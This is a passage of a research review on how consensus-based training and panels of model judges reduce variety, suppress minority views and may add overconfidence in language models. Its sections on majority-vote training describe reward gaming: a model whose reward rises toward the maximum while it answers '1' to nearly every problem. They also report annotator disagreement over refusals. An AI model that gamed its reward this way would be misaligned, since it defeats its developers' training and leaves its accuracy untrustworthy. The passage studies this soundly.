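### Are newer models narrower?

How much variety models lose depends on what researchers count. Wright and colleagues found that newer models tend to make more varied factual claims than older ones. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that a single model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed, although embeddings alone suggested that the models were converging.

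In Parikh's census, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tend to give the common answer more often than their predecessors. Claude models did too, up to Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models, but several later ones have moved away from the consensus. When small and large models were separated, there was no reliable trend across the major developers as a whole. These findings are compatible, because a new model could answer "oak" every time someone asks for a tree and still know more facts about oaks.

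The settings that developers choose also affect how conventional a model's answers are. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, Parikh found that 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 share the same pretrained base, but an answer from the later one, V3.2, was typically only about a third as likely to match other models' answers as an answer from the earlier one. Most of that difference came from V3.2 sampling more widely, and it shrank when Parikh set the temperature to zero. Even after post-training, V3.2 was among the three least conventional models in the census.

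## What happens when models are trained on agreement itself?

When developers reward a model for agreeing with itself, the answers it gives on a single try usually become more accurate for a while, but it stops finding some right answers it used to reach occasionally. With enough training, a small model can start giving the same answer to every question. Training on agreement between outside judges has improved answers to medical questions, but those experiments didn't measure variety.

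### Rewarding the most common answer

Many training questions have no answer key. One way to train on them is to have the model answer each question several times, treat its most common final answer as correct, and reward every attempt that reached it. This method relies on agreement among the model's own samples instead of among outside judges.

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Each 12 earns a reward of 1 and the other attempts earn 0. GRPO converts these rewards into an advantage of +0.77 for each 12 and −1.29 for each of the other attempts. Training therefore makes 12 more likely whether or not it is right. If the right answer is 15, training makes it less likely to win the next vote.

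The usual measure of this loss is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model might answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, giving the same wrong answer to a question each time it misses. Majority-vote training could push the first to 100% and the second to zero. Average accuracy would rise from 40% to 50%, while average pass@16 would fall from about 99% to 50%.

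Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) observed something close to this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition without showing it the answers. Their remedy, EVOL-RL, adds a reward for novelty. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent.

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | EVOL-RL |
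|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (the training problems) | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 39.3 / 75.2 | 43.6 / 65.8 | 49.9 / 80.9 |
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 73.8 / 84.5 | 79.6 / 93.6 |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 34.4 / 85.6 | 35.1 / 73.5 | 38.0 / 87.8 |

After majority-vote training, both figures for the training problems are 16.7%. They can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never, so here it always solves five of the 30 and never solves the other 25. On GPQA, sixteen random guesses among four options would include the right one 99% of the time, so the fall in pass@16 there probably comes more from the model concentrating its guesses on fewer options than from lost knowledge.

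The damage was smaller with more training problems and a larger model. When Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the much larger MATH training set, pass@16 fell by only 0.4 points on MATH-500 and rose from 30.8% to 35.9% on AIME 2025. It still fell from 88.0% to 77.1% on GPQA.

Among questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer was wrong, the share where at least one of its other answers was right fell from 45.1% to 38.3% during majority-vote training on MATH-500. This group of questions changes as the model learns, so some of the fall may have come from easier questions leaving the group.

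### One answer to everything

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, ran majority-vote training for longer, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 7,500 mathematics problems. The model eventually answered "1" to almost everything. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The average training reward rose from 1.35 to almost the maximum of 2, because the model's attempts agreed perfectly. In one example, the model correctly worked out that the answer was −5/3 and then wrote 1.

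Ye and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model in which each possible answer $k$ has a bias, a number that raises its probability on every question. One training step changes that bias in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,z_i=k} A_i$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $z_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. In the example with eight attempts, this comes to +0.48 for 12, −0.32 for 15 and −0.16 for 9. Because all questions share the bias, a win for 12 on one problem makes 12 slightly more likely on the next, where it can win again. Once every attempt gives the same answer, all rewards are equal, all advantages are zero, and the votes no longer provide any pressure to change.

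A KL penalty gives little protection because it is summed over all the words the model writes, and the final answer is only a few of them, so changing the answer adds much less to it than changing the reasoning. However, the proof holds the rest of the model fixed, so it shows that training pushes the model towards one answer, but not that the model always ends up there. A 14-billion-parameter model declined much less, with its accuracy rising from 76.3% to 79.8% and then falling to 75.1%.

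Stopping training in time avoids the worst of this. When Ye and colleagues took the best checkpoint from each majority-vote run, average pass@k was higher than before training for two models, but for the third, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 46.3% to 42.2%. They chose these checkpoints using a validation set with known answers. A developer without an answer key would find it harder to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising as accuracy collapses.

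The paper's remedy still rewards agreement but prevents the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer. Each attempt earns a reward equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer, and training adjusts only the reasoning before the answer. Models trained this way didn't collapse, and they kept giving about as many different answers as a model trained with the answer key. Applying a quarter of the usual training signal to the final answer was also safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse.

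The remedy prevents total collapse better than it preserves rare answers. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama directly on the test questions, plain majority voting cut its pass@8 on AMC from 49% to 31%. With the remedy, pass@8 still fell to 41%.

They also tried a related reward on writing tasks, which have no single right answer to vote for. They rewarded a model for being certain of the words in its answer, and it soon replied to nearly every prompt with three dots. The version that left the answer's words out of training recovered after an early drop in quality. This reward measures confidence rather than agreement between answers, but the result shows that the same kind of shortcut exists outside mathematics.

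### Keeping the vote and adding novelty

EVOL-RL lets the majority decide which attempts earn a positive reward, then uses novelty to rank the attempts on each side. It first turns each attempt's reasoning into an embedding and calculates

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_i + m_i\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the attempt's average similarity to others on its own side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest other attempt on either side. The method rescales these scores separately for the majority and the minority, so that the least novel attempt on each side gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With $\tilde{u}_i$ as the rescaled score, the reward is

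$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if the attempt agrees with the majority}\\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

An attempt without a valid final answer gets −1.

If novelty scores are evenly spaced in the example with eight attempts, the advantages of the five attempts that reached 12 range from +0.42 for the most repetitive to +1.08 for the most novel, and those of the other three range from −1.58 to −0.92. Training therefore reinforces the most novel route to the majority's answer more than twice as strongly as the most repetitive one, but it still discourages minority answers, however novel they are.

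When all eight attempts agree, plain majority voting provides no training signal, but EVOL-RL still ranks the attempts by novelty, with advantages from about −1.5 to +1.5. Training therefore makes the most repetitive solutions less likely, even though their answers match the others. This may help explain the training curves that Zhou and colleagues report. Under both methods, the model's answers became shorter and more predictable at first. With EVOL-RL, length and unpredictability later recovered along with accuracy, but with plain voting they stayed low.

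EVOL-RL also includes a bonus for keeping the choice of each next word uncertain and a looser limit on how quickly training can raise the probability of rare successful attempts. After training on MATH-500, leaving out the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, a larger drop than leaving out either of these parts caused. After training on the 30 AIME problems, however, leaving out either of them usually did more harm than leaving out the novelty reward.

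Among questions the majority vote got wrong, the share with a correct minority answer rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL, while it fell under plain voting over the same period. Since the reward always counts against minority answers, the two supporting parts probably account for some of the increase.

Correct solutions also varied. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model compare pairs of correct solutions to the AIME 2024 problems, and it judged that 22.2% used different approaches after EVOL-RL, compared with 11.1% before training. There were only 51 such pairs after training and 25 before, so the increase is uncertain.

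They also prove that a small bonus for variety need not sacrifice correctness. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus $\lambda$ times the average dissimilarity of two of its solutions. If no two solutions differ by more than $D_{\max}$, and

$$0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{2D_{\max}}$$

then the best possible model gives only correct solutions and uses every correct approach at least some of the time, provided that solutions differ more between approaches than within them. Without the bonus, a model that always used one approach would score just as well. But the proof assumes that the reward identifies correct solutions, which a majority vote can't guarantee. On a question of opinion, EVOL-RL would encourage varied arguments for the majority's view while continuing to suppress the minority's.

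### Two outside judges

Outside judges are less directly tied to the model's own habits, but a single one can still fail badly. Ye and colleagues tried three reward models that score reasoning, one at a time and without an answer key. Each time, accuracy on mathematics fell from about 53% to almost zero within about 40 training steps. Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of agreement between outside judges, using medical and scientific questions and a method they call RaRE.

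Two judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Instead of taking only the rating that each judge outputs, the method reads the probability that the judge gives to each of the five ratings. From these it calculates judge $j$'s expected rating $E_j$ and a confidence $c_j$, which is lower when the probabilities are more spread out:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1+c_2E_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

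If one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, its confidence is 1. If the other splits its probability equally between 2 and 4, its expected rating is 3 and its confidence is 0.5. The confidence-weighted average is 3.67, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

On the medical questions, if the two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points (30% of the scale), the method treats the answer as contested and replaces its reward with the average reward of the uncontested answers to the same prompt. This makes the contested answer's advantage zero, so training neither reinforces nor suppresses it.

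An answer with zero advantage can still become less likely during training. In the Mother's Day example, the judges' scores for the handwritten letter and the pottery lesson differ by five points on a ten-point scale, so a similar rule for three judges would exclude both. The remaining advantages would be +1.4 for flowers and −1.4 for the Father's Day answer, the same as under the lowest-score rule. Training would reinforce only the flowers answer, and as its probability rises, those of the letter and the pottery lesson are likely to fall.

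Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps with no KL penalty. These are its scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions:

| Judges and rule | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Same pair, contested answers dropped | 0.347 |
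| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Same pair, contested answers dropped | 0.364 |

Dropping contested answers helped both pairs, and for Gemini and DeepSeek it removed only about 5% of answers. Dropping more can lower the score, however. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the same pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped and 0.251 with 14% dropped. The score at 14% was worse than with no training.

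Liu and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold removes too much of the training signal and a loose one leaves in too much disagreement. But dropping only 2% of answers lowered the score to 0.273, and it is unclear why removing so few would be worse than removing none. Differences between training runs may be as large as the effect, and the confidence intervals for HealthBench reflect only the choice of test prompts. The 30% threshold also worked best for the other pair of judges, which supports the method.

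GPT-4o-mini was both a judge during training and the grader for these scores. When a model from another company regraded the answers, the full method still came first, at 0.355. Using Gemini and DeepSeek as judges and dropping contested answers scored 0.322, below DeepSeek alone at 0.332. There is therefore stronger evidence that the full method can beat the best single judge than that dropping contested answers alone can. On GPQA, the full method's lead over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

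In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model as judges, the method dropped about a quarter of all answers because the two disagreed. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so most of the disagreement came from its greater leniency rather than a difference in taste. One dropped answer argued that doctors could be justified in overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The rubric required the opposite conclusion, even though the ethical question is contested.

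Liu and colleagues measured quality, response length and cost, but not how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. A model that always gives the same good answer would get the same HealthBench score as one that gives ten different good answers. Their closest measure of sameness is length. When gpt-oss-120b was the only judge, 97% of answers reached 4,000 characters after training, compared with 4% before. The answers clearly converged in form, but this result came from a single judge, and answers of the same length can still give different advice.

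### Repeated rounds of selection

Developers often repeat the cycle, sampling answers from the newly trained model, selecting again and training again, so even a mild filter becomes severe over several rounds. The biased filter that turned the 60/30/10 mix of conventional, unusual and dissenting answers into 72/24/4 in one round would turn the mix into about 87/13/0.5 after three rounds and 94/6/0.1 after five.

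Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran an early test of repeated training on selected answers, though they used an answer key instead of judges to select them. In each round, they sampled 50 answers per problem, then fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or alternated between the two methods. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 61.8% to as much as 72.8%, and gains usually levelled off after four or five rounds.

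Variety fell over the same rounds under all three methods. Both correct and incorrect answers became more alike in wording, embedding distance and the equations they used. Given up to 64 attempts, the first-round model could solve nearly all of the problems that later models newly got right on the first try. Wu and colleagues conclude that repeated training mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

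No judge's taste was involved, so something else must have made the correct answers more alike. The sampling settings are one likely cause. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which favours answers that are already likely. If the temperature applied to whole answers, each round would raise their probabilities to the power 1.33 before rescaling, and four rounds would turn a 60/30/10 mix into roughly 90/10/0.3. This is an approximation, because real sampling applies the temperature one token at a time. Chance adds to the loss, because a type of answer that the model gives 2% of the time will be missing from 36% of sets of 50. A study of repeated consensus filtering would need a comparison group that goes through the same rounds without judges. Otherwise, researchers could wrongly attribute these losses to the panel.

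The number of answers kept for each task also matters. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They tested candidate programs automatically and at first kept only the best passing program for each task. After they fine-tuned the model on these programs, the entropy of its output, a measure of unpredictability, fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

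Cheng and colleagues then kept every program that passed, grouped similar programs together, and chose representatives from each group, for a total of four to eight per task. In each pass through the data, the model trained on one of these at random. The researchers report that this made programs more reliable while limiting the loss of entropy. The tests still removed wrong answers, but the model no longer had to imitate a single winner. A panel of judges choosing among stories, however, has nothing as reliable as automatic tests for separating bad stories from unusual ones.

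### The experiment that is missing

Each of these studies covers part of the question. Zhou and colleagues tracked the range of solutions, but their model voted on its own answers. Ye and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 64 votes with their remedy in place, but only on accuracy, which averaged 34.4%, 34.7% and 34.4%. Liu and colleagues varied the outside judges and the aggregation rule, and measured quality.

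In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Chinese greetings, a task with many acceptable answers. They trained one model with a single model judge and another with a reward model that had learned from a panel. In the panel, one member argued for a greeting, one argued against it, a third decided and a fourth reviewed the decision. When both models started from the same fine-tuned version, people found 91.2% of the greetings for less common occasions acceptable with the panel's reward model and 90.2% with the single judge. Acceptability again measures quality rather than variety.

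A direct test would train copies of the same model on answers selected by one, three, five or nine judges. Separate runs would combine the judgments by mean score, majority vote, unanimity or lowest score. Every run would need to keep the same share of answers, since nine judges who must all agree would otherwise keep far fewer than one judge. One comparison group would train on randomly chosen answers, and another on answers chosen by one judge whose repeated scores are averaged. The second group would separate the effect of agreement between different judges from the effect of less noisy scores.

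The prompts would include questions with one right answer, requests for stories, and opinion questions for which surveys show how people's views divide. After training, researchers would sample perhaps a hundred answers to each prompt, count the different kinds, and measure the share that express each view and the share that are wrong. They would also need several training runs for every setting, because the HealthBench scores moved erratically when Liu and colleagues changed the threshold. If variety fell further with nine judges than with one, at the same quality and the same share of answers kept, that would be good evidence that agreement itself makes models blander.

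## Do minority views disappear?

Minority views can disappear at more than one stage. A panel that keeps a single answer per prompt discards other answers that many people accept, and training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that raters only narrowly preferred. But some disagreement between raters reflects inconsistency rather than a minority view, and one balanced answer can contain several views.

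### Keeping the winner or keeping everything acceptable

Malaysians can date their country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a question can have several acceptable answers, and that a rule that picks only one hides the others.

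The test used 107 prompts about subjects that Malaysians argue over online, such as religion, language and work. Language models wrote three answers to each prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants rated the answers, with three people assigned to each prompt, and marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept all three answers or none.

On 85 prompts (79%), a majority of the raters accepted at least two answers, and on 41 of those a majority accepted all three. A filter that kept every answer with majority support would have retained 232 of the 321 answers. A filter that kept only the winner would have retained 107, and discarded 126 answers that most of their raters had accepted. The choice of rule also changed which answers looked popular:

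| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it was the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts on which most raters accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |

Much of A's apparent lead probably comes from how ties were broken. Two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, and raters accepted B slightly more often than A overall (220 times to 212).

The 79% mostly reflects how easily the raters were satisfied. They accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, at least two answers would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts. Their written reasons are better evidence that they had grounds for accepting more than one answer. On a prompt about using Malay in private companies, all three raters accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and office norms.

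The study is small, and Chua and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so it can't show how either rule would affect a model's answers. The discarded answers also weren't minority views, since most raters accepted them. An answer that only one rater in three accepts fails under both rules. A threshold keeps second and third choices that have broad support, but it keeps a minority view only if it is low enough for a minority to meet. A threshold that low also admits a wrong answer that one rater accepts by mistake.

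### How much disagreement is noise?

Dropping a dissenting judgment loses a minority view only if the judgment reflected one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets in which several people compared or rated the same pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

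| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

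Errors contributed to a minority of the disagreements, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. Most of the disagreement they found was about length and layout. A filter that follows the majority on these pairs will often override someone who wanted a shorter answer, and less often someone with a different moral or political position.

The rate of disagreement can't show how much of it is noise. If all four of MultiPref's annotators preferred the same answer but each picked the wrong one by accident 12% of the time, they would still split on 40% of pairs. A researcher reading a split pair afterwards can usually find some difference that might explain it, so a better test is to ask the same person to judge the pair again.

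Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference in 25 cases. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot. For example, someone was asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave it 87 and then 54. The answer could seem fair or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

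These are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a rough idea. A hundred people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, including three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Most people were fairly consistent, but about a sixth of the paired ratings would be a poor guide to anyone's values. Rating harm is a different task from comparing two answers, and three pairs are very few, so the share of ordinary preference disagreement that is noise remains unknown.

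Removing inconsistent raters can also shift a panel's judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters may have had firmer views, but the consistency measure also favours severe raters, because someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would have made the panel stricter, perhaps without noticing.

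### Judges who take sides

A judge could call a tie when people are split, but model judges rarely treat these pairs differently from pairs on which people agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and in 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when people agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they didn't. Training on such scores pushes a model towards one side of a divided question almost as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

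When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. People who wanted a refusal would lose repeatedly, so picking a winner would do more harm than if the judge sided with different people each time.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found a similar contrast within single models. They gave five models questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were often neutral when they answered the questions, but much more likely to take sides when they judged arguments for the two positions. That doesn't prove the judges favoured a position, because one argument may have been better written.

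### Choosing judges who agree

A minority reading can also disappear before the panel scores anything, if developers choose judges for their agreement with the majority. In Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues' *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models gave the same 15 exam essays scores out of ten, using the same grading regulations and official answer.

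The examiners broadly agreed on 12 of the essays. The other three essays reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decides the case, and the regulations don't specify how to mark that omission. One examiner gave these essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

None of the 26 models reproduced the strict reading. On the three contested essays, 22 models averaged about 5 or more, three fell between the two readings, and GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, averaging 2.3. The three models the researchers studied most closely gave scores from 5.5 to 7. Some of those scores are nearer to the examiners' overall average of about 5 than to the majority's marks, so they could reflect a compromise as easily as the majority's view.

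Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that the usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse. Developers tend to pick the model whose scores best match the average of a human panel, and a model that shared the dissenter's reading would match that average badly. They didn't test this separately, but the table, calculated from their published scores, shows how far each judge's scores are from the three examiners' average, in points per essay.

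| Judge | All 15 essays | The 12 uncontested essays |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect copy of the strict examiner | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A developer choosing among these four would reject the copy of a qualified examiner because of three essays, even though that examiner's marks make up a third of the average. The study had only one dissenter and one exam question, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the strict reading is better. If the strict reading is wrong, excluding it removes an error, but the selection method would exclude it even if it were right.

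Human panels go through similar selection. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation in *The Consensus Trap*. They report that developers often treat agreement with other workers as a sign of a good annotator, and that, to avoid losing pay, workers may give the answer they think the client wants. Developers also remove examples that annotators disagree on, as in the original release of HelpSteer2, which left out those with the most disagreement.

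### From 51% to nearly everything

Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, and a reward model learns this split perfectly. The reward model then scores A slightly higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model trained only to maximise this score will always answer A, even if no judge makes a mistake.

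With a KL penalty, the result also depends on the starting model. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the odds of A over B at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The last three columns show how often the trained model would choose A.

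| Raters who prefer A | A's share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 51% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 51% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 99.98% | almost 100% |

With $\beta=1$, the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly if the starting model gives both answers equally often. If the starting model gives one answer more often, the trained model mostly does the same, even when that answer is less popular with raters. Xiao and colleagues emphasise this bias towards the starting model, which remains even if the reward model is perfect. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a model that almost never gives one of the two answers before training can still almost never give it afterwards, even when most raters prefer it. With a small $\beta$, as in much current practice, the majority's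 answer dominates instead, however narrow the majority, and that is probably the greater danger today.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether real starting models are lopsided enough to cause collapse by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But these probabilities are for exact texts. Every extra word makes a text less probable, so a long answer will look extremely unlikely beside a short one even if both express the same opinion. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the models had dropped one side of an argument.

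Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its score, so the model matches the reward model's preferences regardless of the starting model. Spreading probability onto nonsense would also earn the bonus, so the practical version gives it only for answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. The mismatch with the reward model, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

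This method can preserve a minority view only if the reward model has learned that the view exists. If a developer records only the majority's verdict on each pair, a 51–49 split becomes 100–0 in the training data, which can also make a model overconfident. A view that the starting model rarely expresses may also not qualify for the bonus.

### Several views in one answer

So far, each answer has stood for one view, but a model can also give the same answer every time and include several views in it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that training moved Llama 2 toward such answers. They put 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics to the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, asking each question five times, and had GPT-4 sort the answers.

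The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. Its answers to the same question were also more alike, with average vocabulary overlap rising from 0.17 to 0.36. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model became less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton pluralistic. Measures that only compare answers with each other, like the one behind the Olmo 3 results on value-laden prompts, would show the loss of variety between answers but miss the wider range of views within each answer.

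Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, when the base model's answers contained information missing from the chat model's answer, they were mostly unhelpful. This is reassuring about common views but is weak evidence about rare ones, because a view that appears in 2% of the base model's answers would be missing from 90% of sets of five answers. GPT-4 also judged which answers were helpful, so if model judges undervalue unusual answers, the test would hide the loss. Presenting both sides is also not always an improvement, as with the test's question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

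A consensus filter may encourage answers that present several opinions, because judges who disagree can each find their own view in them. *Diverging Preferences* gives a hint of this. In that paper, a model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear request, and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. However, this was a single judge, and the requests were ambiguous rather than controversial.

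### The Habermas Machine

The most detailed evidence on whether a search for agreement can respect a minority comes from groups of people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a statement the members of a group can endorse on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

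Each group member (there are usually five) first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Near-copies of a draft can't affect the outcome under this rule, which avoids the weakness of the Borda count described earlier. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

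This is a consensus filter in which each judge stands in for a member of the group. In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred its initial statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and preferred its revised statements to the initial ones in 64% to 68% of comparisons.

Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by using embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The increase came after group members had criticised the initial statement, a step that ordinary panels of judges don't have.

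The process gave the minority extra weight in the text but left fewer people holding minority opinions. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge in this way. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements leaned that way.

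*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay, notes that a different voting rule could be chosen to give minorities more influence. But no voting rule can select a view that is missing from all the drafts.

### Preserved or diluted?

A weight of 0.36 shows where a statement lies between two sides, but not how it combines them. For example, one answer about Malaysian independence might explain that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia formed in 1963, while another might give the date as "around 1960". Both fall between the two positions, but the first preserves each of them and the second is a compromise that nobody believes. Outside readers who compared the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators saw no clear difference in whether they included the minority's view.

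A balanced answer preserves a minority view if a reader could learn from it what the minority thinks and why. It dilutes the view if it only softens the majority's position or mentions that some people disagree. Counting answers that present both sides, as Lake and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish preserved views from diluted ones. A stricter test would be to ask people who hold the minority view whether they recognise it in the answer.

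When a system has to reach one decision, *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) suggests following courts, which issue a single binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting judges' opinions alongside it. A model could do the same when it recommends a policy or grades a legal essay. A short story or a one-word answer can't include a dissent, so a minority taste appears there only if the model sometimes gives a different answer.

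## Do models become too sure of themselves?

Training often makes models overconfident, and consensus filters can add to this. A filter may replace a divided vote with a single label, its judges may prefer a confident tone, and it may narrow a model's answers until their agreement reveals little. The loss from single labels follows from arithmetic, and there is good evidence that many judges prefer a confident tone. Narrowing clearly happens, but its effect on confidence varies a lot between models. None of the experiments below compares models trained on one judge with models trained on several.

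### When a divided vote becomes one label

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment offensive and 40% wouldn't. If a developer records only the majority's verdict, a model that learns this label perfectly gives "offensive" a probability of 100%. A model that learns from the separate votes gives it 60%. To compare the two, ask one more person, and take the squared difference between the model's probability $q$ and that person's answer, which is 1 for "offensive" and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of people say "offensive", the expected error is

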